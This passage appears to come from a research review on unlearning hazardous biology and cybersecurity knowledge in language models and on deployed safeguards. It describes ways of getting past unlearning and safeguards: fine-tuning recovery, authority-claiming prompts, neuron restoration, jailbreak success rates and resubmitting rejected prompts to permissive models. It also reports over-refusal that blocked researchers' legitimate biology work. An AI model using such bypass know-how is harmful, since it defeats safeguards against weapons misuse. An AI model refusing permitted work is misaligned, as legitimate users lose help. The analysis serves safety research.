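The main experiments used the original version. The researchers stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. On Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect reduced the average probability per token of correct answers about hazardous biology from 0.160 to 0.017, while five older methods left it between 0.136 and 0.160. Fine-tuning the RepSelect model on other hazardous facts then raised the probability only to 0.033. MMLU accuracy stayed within one or two per cent of its original value.

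Sondej and colleagues also ran their procedure without weakening the common directions, to isolate the effect of that step. This version changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text too much before it could remove the knowledge. Both versions used the same model, texts and unlearning loss, so the difference must come from how the update treated those directions. This is good evidence that much of the usual damage is avoidable even in an ordinary network.

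The same experiments suggest why relearning is often quick. Within the directions analysed, the 50 strongest received 34% of a fine-tuning attacker's update, 33 to 41% of the older unlearning methods' updates, and about 6% of RepSelect's. If unlearning mainly damages general biological concepts, training on ordinary biology texts can repair them, and the hazardous facts may become usable again without anyone supplying them. When Sondej and colleagues limited the attacker to the weaker directions that RepSelect had changed, it recovered even less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

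### Where removing common directions may not help

RepSelect was much less successful with harmful tendencies than with facts. After it unlearned advice on abusing animals, Llama's average per-token probability of harmful answers fell only from 0.156 to 0.128, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.178. Fine-tuning would also have made the original model more harmful, so the rise doesn't mean that unlearning had no effect. The researchers put the reduction at about 13% per token, which compounds over a long answer.

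Sondej and Yang had anticipated the difficulty. A dangerous fact is rare, but a tendency such as deceptiveness may appear in many training texts, so a method that protects common directions could protect the tendency too. The same might be true of a general skill, such as finding flaws in software. If the skill is common to all the harmful texts, RepSelect would weaken the part of the update that would remove it.

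The biology test avoids this problem because it targets individual facts. Its forget set has three short paraphrases for each of 189 questions, with as little harmless context as possible. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. The test's measures of damage, general Wikipedia text and an MMLU average, are also too broad to show a loss confined to virology.

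In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a two-phase method that addresses closely related knowledge more directly. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while holding accuracy steady on retained examples that are less related to it. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises violations of a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training. The second phase tries to reduce the damage to retained examples that are closely related to the forget set. It removes the part of each update that would undo the forgetting, and uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions, as an additional restraint.

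Cheng and colleagues report better removal and retention than existing methods on several tasks and architectures. Removing the target knowledge first and restoring related knowledge second makes sense, because a method that has to protect all closely related knowledge from the start may never remove enough. But the second phase can only succeed if the related knowledge can return without bringing back the removed knowledge. For closely linked facts, that depends on whether the removed facts can be inferred from the restored ones, as well as on the geometry of the model's representations.

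### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far look for orthogonal directions, which is a serious limitation if the network uses superposition. In the pentagon example, such a method could find at most two directions for five features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to find all five. It learns a long list of directions dⱼ and approximates each activation with only a few of them:

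h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Here b is a fixed offset, and most of the strengths fⱼ are zero. A developer can remove feature k by subtracting fₖdₖ whenever that feature is active. If the autoencoder has correctly separated the features, this leaves the others unchanged, even if their directions overlap with dₖ. Superposition would then no longer be an obstacle, but knowledge that harmful and harmless tasks both use would still be, because the autoencoder would presumably represent it as a feature that is active in both.

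Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Setting a single biology feature to a negative value could remove the answers to some WMDP questions with few side effects outside biology, while setting it to zero had little effect. When they changed many features at once to remove more topics, the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

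Pushing a feature below zero does more than delete it, because it adds a new signal in the opposite direction. That signal could disturb overlapping features that the autoencoder had separated correctly. The need for negative values may also mean that the autoencoder had captured only part of the knowledge. Either problem would be a fault in the method, so the side effects don't show that the knowledge was inseparable from harmless knowledge. The small damage outside biology is also weak evidence that the knowledge was separable, since the subjects most likely to share facts with hazardous biology are inside biology.

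A whole subject may also involve many features, such as the roughly 600 that Rathi and Radford found for medicine. If a developer had to edit them all, small errors in each could add up.

### What a fixed model can show

RepSelect's results suggest that much of the damage older methods cause when removing specific facts comes from crude updates, and that a developer can avoid this damage without a new network. Entanglement still matters because it makes crude updates cause damage elsewhere, but the harmful and harmless parts were separable enough for a more careful update to avoid most of that damage.

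Failures are harder to interpret. OBU left most of the cybersecurity knowledge in place even without its projector, so its poor result is weak evidence of whether that knowledge was shared. A failure would be better evidence for dual-use overlap if the same method, with the same settings, could easily remove other facts from the same layers, and could also remove the hazardous facts once the protection was taken away. Even then, the harmful and harmless knowledge might merely share directions in that particular network.

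Running RepSelect on the six Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues, which separate biology to different degrees, would help resolve this. If RepSelect did equally little damage in all six, a careful algorithm could largely make up for a badly organised network. If it did less damage in the models that separate biology more, how the network is organised would still matter. Any damage that remained in the most separated model would be the best place to look for dual-use facts, though a better algorithm might avoid that damage too.

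## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is still in the network

Researchers mostly judge an unlearning method by what the model no longer answers, but a model can stop answering and still contain the information. This is obvious when the method doesn't change the network. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as a function h that prepares the prompt, a network π, and a rule g that turns the network's predictions into text. Some methods change only h, for example by adding an instruction not to answer, and others change only g. Anyone with full access can recover the information by restoring the original h or g, because π is unchanged. If a method does change π, it is much harder to tell whether the information is gone.

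### Training on some facts to recover others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed an experiment to test whether unlearned facts are still in the network. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then asks about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger explains that the fine-tuning should make the model try to answer, which won't help if the other facts are gone.

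Mutual information makes the argument more exact. Let W be the weights after unlearning, T the facts used for fine-tuning and V the facts held back for the test. Then

I(W,T;V) = I(T;V) + I(W;V|T)

The left side is the information that the weights and the fine-tuning facts, T, together contain about V. If T contains no information about V, the first term on the right is zero, so any success beyond guessing has to come from the weights.

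One of the four datasets fits this description almost perfectly. It pairs random names with random birth years, and Deeb and Roger first taught these pairs to the model. The other datasets cover the dates of major events, questions from WMDP without near-duplicates, and questions from MMLU, divided so that T and V never share a subject. For unlearning, Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers.

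After fine-tuning, no method came close to halving accuracy on V, even at settings strong enough to start destroying the model. Roger concludes that these methods are much closer to refusal training than to removal. But halving accuracy is a demanding standard on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. A model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost only a third of its accuracy but more than half of its margin above guessing. The results are therefore stronger evidence against complete removal than against partial removal.

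Other early work recovered knowledge without fine-tuning, which could itself teach the model the knowledge being tested for. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, developed ways to extract hazardous knowledge without changing the weights. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. They found that RMU works partly by flooding the model with noise when the text is hazardous. Undoing this restored much, but not all, of the knowledge.

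### Anthropic's study of 23 models

A study from November 2026 suggests that unlearned knowledge often remains in the network. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined 23 publicly available models in which other methods had been used to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the models retained knowledge, although the models' accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions had fallen towards the level of guessing. Their general performance held up.

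Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Random guessing would pick the correct answer a quarter of the time. But the original model must have answered some questions correctly because the right answer sounded plausible, and a model that never learned the subject could do the same. The comparison would be more informative with such a model as a baseline.

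The evidence from inside the networks is stronger. In models that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. According to Infobae, this adds noise that disrupts how the model calculates answers without deleting the knowledge. Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons partly recovered the lost answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Because the few dozen neurons had become so much more active, they were more likely interfering with the knowledge than storing it.

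Models treated with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and two related methods seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. The damage in these models also extended to text unrelated to cybersecurity. A method can therefore damage harmless knowledge without removing the harmful knowledge, so collateral damage is not evidence of removal.

An unlearned model can suppress knowledge without refusing to answer. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested several models that had unlearned hazardous biology. Only one had a clear direction in its activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction cut its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but did not restore the missing knowledge.

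Some of the surviving knowledge may never have been a target. *SHRED* (2026) examined five WMDP cybersecurity questions whose correct answers shared a keyword with the texts used for unlearning. Only one of the five asked about something the texts taught. Five questions are very few, but if the pattern is general, a model that fails most of the test after training on these texts must have lost something broader than individual facts, such as its ability to respond normally to cybersecurity text. Shone and Dunlap similarly doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge missing from the forget set.

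The study didn't measure whether the 23 models could help anyone carry out an attack, and it didn't include any of Anthropic's commercial systems.

### Microsoft's test with hostile prompts

The same month, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) publicised a test that changes only the questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about the invented authors from *TOFU*, then tried four methods of making it unlearn two of them. The usual measure is how closely the model resembles one that never learned about those authors, with 1 as the best score. Three methods scored at least 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765.

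A second language model then wrote and revised prompts to get the answers out of the unlearned model, and a third scored how much each response revealed. The attacks succeeded 72.8 to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Prompts that claimed special authority worked best and multiple-choice prompts worked worst.

These figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. A response counted as a success if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person who checked ten responses disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. Two of those three were plausible but wrong answers that had counted as leaks. In the paper's main example, the model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from his surname. The right baseline is the success rate of the same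 attacks on a model that never learned about the authors.

Translating the questions into seven other languages, without hostile prompting, produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. Gupta and colleagues warn that they measured this differently, so the figure isn't directly comparable. The model had also learned about the authors in English, and may never have been able to say much about them in Arabic or Hindi.

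Whether a fact survives unlearning may depend more on the method than on the fact. Leakage scores for different methods were only weakly correlated, at between −0.02 and 0.29. If a fact's connections to other knowledge determined how hard it was to remove, the same facts should leak whichever method the developer used. This is only modest evidence, because noise in the scoring would weaken any correlation.

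### Looking for the fact inside the network

*Compared to What?* (2026) supplies baselines that many tests lack. The researchers compared unlearned versions of two models, GPT-2 and Qwen3, with versions that had learned certain facts about people, versions that had never learned them, and versions that had learned them but did not output them. They made this last group by freezing the lower layers and changing only the upper ones, which ensured that the knowledge was still in the network.

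The GPT-2 model that had never learned the facts gave a person's true city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one chance in 8,000. After negative preference optimisation, the averages in two runs were −33 (about one chance in 200 trillion) and −36. Part of this drop was general damage, because the log-probabilities of answers about people no model had learned about also fell, by 10 to 17. But those of the answers to be forgotten fell by a further 8 to 10 in GPT-2 and 13 to 32 in Qwen3. This measure flagged every unlearned model, including some in which probes (simple classifiers trained to find knowledge in a model's activations) had found nothing.

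An unusually low probability for the true answer can reveal that answer. For example, someone who knows that a model avoids the true city could look for the city it avoids most. The low probability shows that some information about the fact remains in the network, but not that the original memory is intact, because unlearning may have erased that memory and then trained the model to avoid the answer.

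*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) applies a similar standard to yes-or-no questions. A model that knows nothing about a person should be uncertain, but one method taught a model to answer "yes" whenever the person's name appeared. The paper concludes that its own method removes knowledge because it produces uncertainty. That conclusion seems premature, since a developer can train a model to give uncertain answers just as easily as wrong ones. Uncertainty is necessary for removal but doesn't prove it.

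The best evidence that some methods erase knowledge comes from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which uses a model's internal signals to test whether it recognises a correct answer. The table gives the scores for facts that were originally in the model and for facts that never were.

| Treatment | Originally known facts | Never-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Training to hide answers | 0.85 | 0.30 |
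| Circuit breaking | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| RMU, Gemma-2-9B | 0.39, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| RMU, Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.36, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Negative preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.38, down from 0.85 | 0.35 |

The signal survives when a model hides what it knows, but after unlearning it falls almost to the level of a model that never had the knowledge. The paper treats this drop as erasure. However, RMU also lowered Zephyr's score from 0.91 to 0.46, even though Arditi and Chughtai had restored much of that model's knowledge by undoing RMU's noise. The noise may have disrupted the signal too. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because circuit breaking also scrambles activations on hazardous text and the signal survived. Perhaps RMU disrupts an earlier or more important step.

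When the researchers removed only cybersecurity, the readings for other subjects also fell, from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. If noise can lower the readings, these drops don't necessarily mean that the model lost any biology or chemistry either.

### Why training blocks knowledge

A model may keep knowledge but stop using it because training finds the most direct way to produce the output it rewards. This is a third explanation, since neither dual-use facts nor entanglement obviously predicts that result. The forget loss depends only on the model's output or, in RMU, on the activations in one layer, so it doesn't measure whether the fact is still stored somewhere in the network.

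A very simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose it stores n facts with strengths a₁ to aₙ, and all of them reach the output through one gate of strength b. The answer to question i has strength aᵢb, and at first every aᵢ and b are equal to 1. Unlearning then takes small gradient steps to reduce

L = ½ Σᵢ (aᵢb)²

so that

rate of change of aᵢ = −aᵢb²
rate of change of b = −b Σᵢ aᵢ²

Unlearning any answer weakens the gate, but it weakens only that answer's stored fact, so the gate closes long before the facts disappear. Throughout training, Σᵢ aᵢ² − b² stays at its original value, n − 1, where aᵢ is the strength of fact i, b is the strength of the gate, and n is the number of facts. As b approaches zero, each fact's strength approaches √((n − 1)/n). With 100 facts, each fact keeps 99.5% of its strength when the answers are gone.

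If an attacker now trains the network on fact 1 until its answer is back at full strength, the gate opens to about 0.79. The other 99 answers then return to 78% of their original strength, though the attacker never supplied them, because the network only had to reopen the gate to recover them. Deeb and Roger found the same kind of recovery when they tested real models.

Some findings in language models fit the idea that unlearning can block access to knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) studied gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set. This reduced the contribution of neurons that supported the target knowledge, but only in the last layers. It also created neurons that counteracted the knowledge, mainly in the parts of attention that decide which tokens to connect, where they cut the links between a question and its answer. Training on a single form of wording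 or question only requires blocking one route to a fact, and *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that unlearning a fact in one form left it largely intact in others.

When *Erase or Hide?* penalised the growth of opposing neurons, the reduction spread across many parts of the network instead of staying in the last layers. The network was the same, so its organisation alone had not made suppression of the knowledge inevitable.

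### What entanglement adds

The simple network suppresses its facts even though none of them shares anything with harmless knowledge, so suppression can happen even in a perfectly separated network. The results with random birthdays suggest that it can also happen without dual-use overlap, because a made-up person's birth year has no other use.

Entanglement can still make suppression more likely. With only one fact behind the gate, n − 1 is zero, so the stored number and the gate both shrink to zero and the network forgets the fact. But suppose the stored number a₁ also helps produce a harmless answer of strength a₁c, which the retain set holds at 1. Then a₁ can't be zero, so the only way to satisfy both losses is to close the gate and leave the stored number in place.

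Overlaps like this seem to be common. *CLUE* (2025) looked for "conflict neurons", which are used for both the forget set and the retain set, and found them in nearly all the MLP blocks. But training those neurons on both sets at once reduced their number and moved the processing of the two sets to places that overlap less. This suggests at least some of the sharing can be undone after training.

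Entanglement may also influence which methods researchers choose. Infobae reports the view that a method that truly erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because it would also damage connected knowledge. Researchers looking for low scores on hazardous questions and high scores on everything else would then tend to choose methods that suppress hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

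If a network kept a subject separate, a developer could delete that knowledge directly. Shilov and colleagues did this with SGTM, and biology was then much harder to restore than after RMU. Gradient ascent on the same network might still only block access to the knowledge without deleting it. Nobody appears to have tested this, though the six Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues would be suitable. If entanglement is the main reason unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of deleting it, the removed biology should return more slowly in the models that separate it more.

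The choice of what to edit also matters in an ordinary network. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that how well unlearning lasts depends heavily on the method researchers use to choose which components to train. Sondej and Yang argue that methods that rely only on backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, deactivate capabilities without removing them. Their own method, CIR, starts from the same gradients but filters them first, so the problem may be mainly that the other methods use them unfiltered.

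### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce another model's outputs. It can show whether an unlearned model relearns a fact quickly because the fact was suppressed or because the model kept related knowledge. The student should learn the related knowledge from the outputs, but not the suppressed fact. If the student relearns the fact much more slowly than the model it copied, the difference comes from something in that model's weights that didn't appear in its outputs.

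*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting weights affect how easily removed abilities return. Student models trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned model took on its behaviour and were much harder to retrain in the removed abilities. The researchers also trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted material. No unlearning method could have a better target, yet a little fine-tuning still brought the ability back. Poorly chosen target outputs therefore can't be the whole reason that unlearning suppresses abilities instead of removing them, and the starting weights must matter too.

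These results also suggest that much of the hidden ability was unnecessary for the abilities the model was supposed to keep, because the student learned those without it. However, the most controlled tests used languages and arithmetic, whose parts are probably easier to separate than knowledge of weapons and vaccines. Distillation also repeats much of the computation used in training, and it can remove only knowledge that the model's outputs don't reveal. For example, if a model gives the correct city an absurdly low probability, a student that copies every probability will learn to avoid that city too.

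### When a test supplies the knowledge it looks for

Some apparent recoveries may be new learning. One reader of Roger's post suggested that removing everything a model knew about Harry Potter might leave a gap that exactly fit the missing knowledge. A little fine-tuning on the books could then restore far more than the tester had supplied. On this view, recovering knowledge through fine-tuning doesn't show that it was in the model before the test.

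Roger replied that a gap in knowledge that is so easy to fill gives little protection. An attacker could fill it too, and a model might detect the gap and infer what was missing. For example, if someone had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could reverse the answers.

The test's formula allows this because I(W;V|T) can be positive even when I(W;V) is zero, as in the earlier example of a system that stores only whether two bits agree. The test therefore measures what an attacker with T could recover, which is what a developer worried about misuse needs to know. It is a less reliable guide to what the weights contained before the attack. For random birthdays this difference hardly matters, because ordinary training is unlikely to store one person's birth year as a function of another's.

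The objection is more serious for real subjects, where T may teach something useful about V, much as other proteins taught the models of Maiwald and colleagues something about viral ones. A tester can correct for this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge, such as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. If o, u and f are the accuracies of the original, unlearned and filtered models after identical fine-tuning, then

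share of the knowledge still recoverable = (u − f)/(o − f)

Suppose the original model scores 60%, the unlearned model 50% and the filtered model 40%. Half of the original model's advantage over the filtered model has survived unlearning. A tester who had no filtered model and used the guessing level of 25% as the baseline would estimate that 71% of the advantage had survived.

Recovery tests can also miss knowledge that is still in the network. Roger imagines a method that makes a model output hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and also makes it resist fine-tuning. The facts would still be in the weights, but a tester without the password would conclude that they were gone. He doubts that any model can resist determined fine-tuning for long, and notes that existing defences have failed when attackers changed the learning rate or trained an adapter instead of the full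 network. A tester who tries only one kind of fine-tuning could mistake such a defence for removal.

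## Deployed models that keep the knowledge and restrict its use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control what users get without removing any knowledge. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, usually a separate model that reads the conversation and stops it if the subject looks dangerous. It can also reserve some abilities for users it has vetted. All of these safeguards can leave everything the model learned in its weights. A safeguard might still block an answer that the model could give a vaccine researcher, but that wouldn't be damage from erasing entangled knowledge.

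According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for Mythos. Anything that Mythos can answer and Fable blocks is therefore still available from the weights. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that researchers at Cisco, a US technology company, tried to get round the safeguards of 15 models from five developers, with success rates between 8 and 88%. Each success indicates that the model could already produce the answer its safeguards were meant to block.

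### The CDC and the hantavirus outbreak

One reported case of over-blocking involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In April 2026, people began to fall ill on a cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina, and three died. Doctors first identified hantavirus as a cause on 2 May. Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026) describes a slow response, with the CDC issuing its first alert to US doctors only on 8 May.

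The Wall Street Journal later reported that Claude's restrictions had hampered CDC researchers during a hantavirus outbreak, presumably this one. Digital Trends, summarizing the Journal's investigation, writes that the restrictions "reportedly interfered" with researchers trying to work with information about a pathogen. The Next Web makes the stronger claim that Claude "blocked" them. The difference matters because an interruption that people can get round by rephrasing is much less serious than one that stops the work. Neither account names the Claude model, quotes a request or gives the length of the delay.

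Even on the weaker version, researchers with as good a claim to pathogen information as anyone ran into a safeguard meant for attackers. We can't tell why without seeing their requests. They may have asked for something an attacker would also want, such as what helps the virus pass from person to person, which would be dual-use overlap. Or a classifier may have reacted to the name of a virus in a harmless list of patients.

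*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a first-hand account of a similar problem. A vaccine researcher found that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their answers to a scientific question. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered it more fully and then helped design the vaccine's epitopes, the parts of a pathogen that the immune system recognises. This is one person's unverified account, but it describes a specific case in which two models' safeguards held up legitimate work.

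### Reluctance to refuse, and plain mistakes

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's leaders have hesitated to let its models refuse biology questions on a large scale, because people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often. The same investigation also found cases where ChatGPT answered questions it should have refused. Hundreds of users had asked it about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who examined some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate.

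Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, says in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

Some of the over-refusal has nothing to do with dual-use facts. In July 2026, users posted screenshots of Fable 5 flagging questions about mitochondria, open problems in cancer research, and how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Metamorphosis is no use to someone building a weapon, so the dual-use problem didn't require Anthropic to block the caterpillar question. The notice on one flagged message called the safeguards "intentionally broad". An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that the launch version blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

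Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The facts of biology had not changed, so Anthropic evidently considered most of the earlier blocking unnecessary.

This is the closest thing to a published error rate for a deployed model, but it doesn't show how many of the blocked requests came from legitimate users, either among the 85% no longer blocked or the 15% that still are. A company can also reduce its blocks by building a more accurate classifier or by accepting more risk, and the percentage doesn't show which it did.

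A classifier is also a neural network, so it can be entangled too. If its activations for "how does this virus enter a cell?" are close to its activations for a weapons question, it may block both, even though a better trained classifier could separate them. Over-blocking may therefore still come from a badly organised network somewhere in the system, though not from erasure.

### The same words from two people

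The strongest argument for dual-use overlap is that a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same question. The researcher should get an answer and the attacker shouldn't, but a rule based only on the question has to treat them alike, no matter which classifier it uses.

We can work out what this costs. Let p be the probability that a given request comes from an attacker, H the harm of answering an attacker, and B the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Answering everyone who sends that request costs pH on average, and refusing everyone costs (1 − p)B. The best rule that reads only the request picks the cheaper option, so its average cost is

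min(pH, (1 − p)B)

A better classifier can't reduce this, because nothing in the two requests distinguishes them. Storing the knowledge in a less entangled way wouldn't help either.

For example, suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a virus. One is an attacker and the rest are researchers, and helping the attacker would be 5,000 times as bad as turning away one researcher. If turning away one researcher counts as one unit of harm, answering everyone does 5,000 units and refusing everyone does 999, so the developer should refuse everyone. Now suppose the developer can check who is asking, with a procedure that approves 90% of researchers and 1% of attackers. Answering only the approved users does about 100 units of harm to researchers who fail the check, plus an expected 50 from the 1% chance of helping the attacker, for a total of about 150 instead of 999.

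The check would be useless if more than about 18% of attackers passed it, because answering even the approved users would then do more harm than refusing them.

An attacker can copy a researcher's wording, so a harmful request can be identical to a legitimate one. Some of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) nearly fit this description. In one, someone used Claude to prepare a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that the research raised no alarm at first. Anthropic became suspicious after noticing that the account had come through a reselling service.

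In another case, a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic accepts that such research has legitimate uses, including vaccine development (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). This application was particularly worrying because it was linked to a military research institute but described the researchers as civilians. Despite this link, Anthropic told The New York Times that it didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

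*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that protecting such content will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". Anthropic chose these cases itself and withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, so outsiders can't check its reading of them. It also sells access to the models and might prefer a solution that lets it keep serving pharmaceutical companies, but the argument would hold without the cases.

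This argument applies less widely than people sometimes assume, though. It holds only when attackers and researchers make the same request, and they often want different things. A long conversation may reveal a purpose that a single question hides. Sometimes a developer can also give a less detailed answer that is enough for the researcher but little help to the attacker. The argument is strongest for a shared fact, the simplest of the three kinds of overlap, when the harmless use needs that fact in full.

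Where the dual-use problem applies, it is a stronger objection to unlearning than to refusal. Removing knowledge from the weights removes it for every user, and the developer has to decide before anyone has asked. Even if the network were so well organised that the developer could remove a dangerous fact without affecting anything else, a vaccine researcher who needed that fact would still go without it.

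### Sorting by user

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted-access programmes, which vet people before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that AI companies could "piggyback" on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous biological material.

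Fable and Mythos are the same model released under two sets of safeguards, so a company doesn't have to train two models to restrict what some users can access. Removable modules such as GRAM's could do much the same inside the network by switching on a subject only for approved users. As an intermediate option, Anthropic may send Fable users' biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, an older model it considers safer for those subjects.

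Falling back to a weaker model lowers the stakes, but it doesn't distinguish attackers from honest scientists, because both get less help. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the US was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic considered the work clearly dual-use. Singh reports that classifiers kept this researcher away from the more capable models, but that the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones over several weeks.

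Determined users can also get round identity checks. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya application, the operator of the platform used for it restored access with new identities. The platform also sent prompts that Claude had rejected to more permissive models. The vaccine researcher did essentially the same thing by switching to DeepSeek. In the 1,000-request example, a 1% pass rate for attackers may be realistic for an amateur, but it looks too low for a state.

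Vetting also excludes some honest people. A student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, so these users are presumably the most likely to be among the 100 who fail the check.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue for some limits that don't depend on who is asking. In their view, a model should not give detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal in any context, because attackers already present harmful requests as educational ones. Such limits can be combined with trusted access, since refusing is better even for approved users if H is large enough. Developers could apply fixed limits to the worst requests and vet users for the rest, though there is disagreement about which requests belong in each group.

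### Token Inoculation

*Mark, Don't Erase* (NAVER AI Lab, July 2026) presents Token Inoculation, a method meant to make refusals more precise without checking who is asking. It deliberately teaches the model the answers it must refuse.

The method trains the model in two stages. The researchers first scored each sentence in a collection of hazardous biology papers by whether its wording was closer to terms about manipulating pathogens or to clinical terms. They put a special marker before the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold, then trained the model further on these papers and on ordinary text. Next, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions with answers preceded by the marker, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker. The model learns to connect hazardous answers with the marker. The provider never inserts the marker when the public uses the model,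 so the model refuses hazardous questions.

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the study. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests, on which a refusal counts as a wrong answer. For the other columns, the model wrote its own answers, and language models judged them.

| Method | Hazardous biology, correct | Harmless subjects, correct | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
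|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.8 | 50.3 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

Token Inoculation and refusal training used the same refusals and the same ordinary examples, but the refusal-trained model was not trained on the hazardous answers. On the multiple-choice test, it refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the Token Inoculation model refused 33. The questions and the facts behind them were the same for both models, so better training could have avoided at least 64 of the 97 refusals.

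The remaining 33 are harder to diagnose. In the activations of the refusal-trained and inoculated models, 43% of the virology questions lie inside the region that contains 90% of the hazardous ones. This overlap could come from facts the two sets of questions share, or only from the way this network arranges them.

RMU does nearly as well on the multiple-choice tests. But when it answers hazardous questions in writing, the RMU model hardly ever refuses and is usually wrong, and twice as many of its responses contain usable detail. It doesn't refuse virology questions either, though a confident wrong answer may be worse for a student than a refusal.

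Token Inoculation lowered the share of virology questions the model answered correctly by only about five percentage points, but the model refused 30% of the questions, so a user would find it more restrictive than the small drop implies. The original model got most of these questions wrong, so many refusals probably replaced wrong answers. The method was less successful on Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on harmless subjects fell from 71.9% to 56.2% and accuracy on hazardous biology fell only to 30.2%.

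To find out why the method works, the researchers varied the share of correct answers among the marked hazardous examples from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, but it fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medicine out of training left their models worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. If a model needs to know a subject to recognise its dangerous parts, removing the knowledge makes selective refusal harder.

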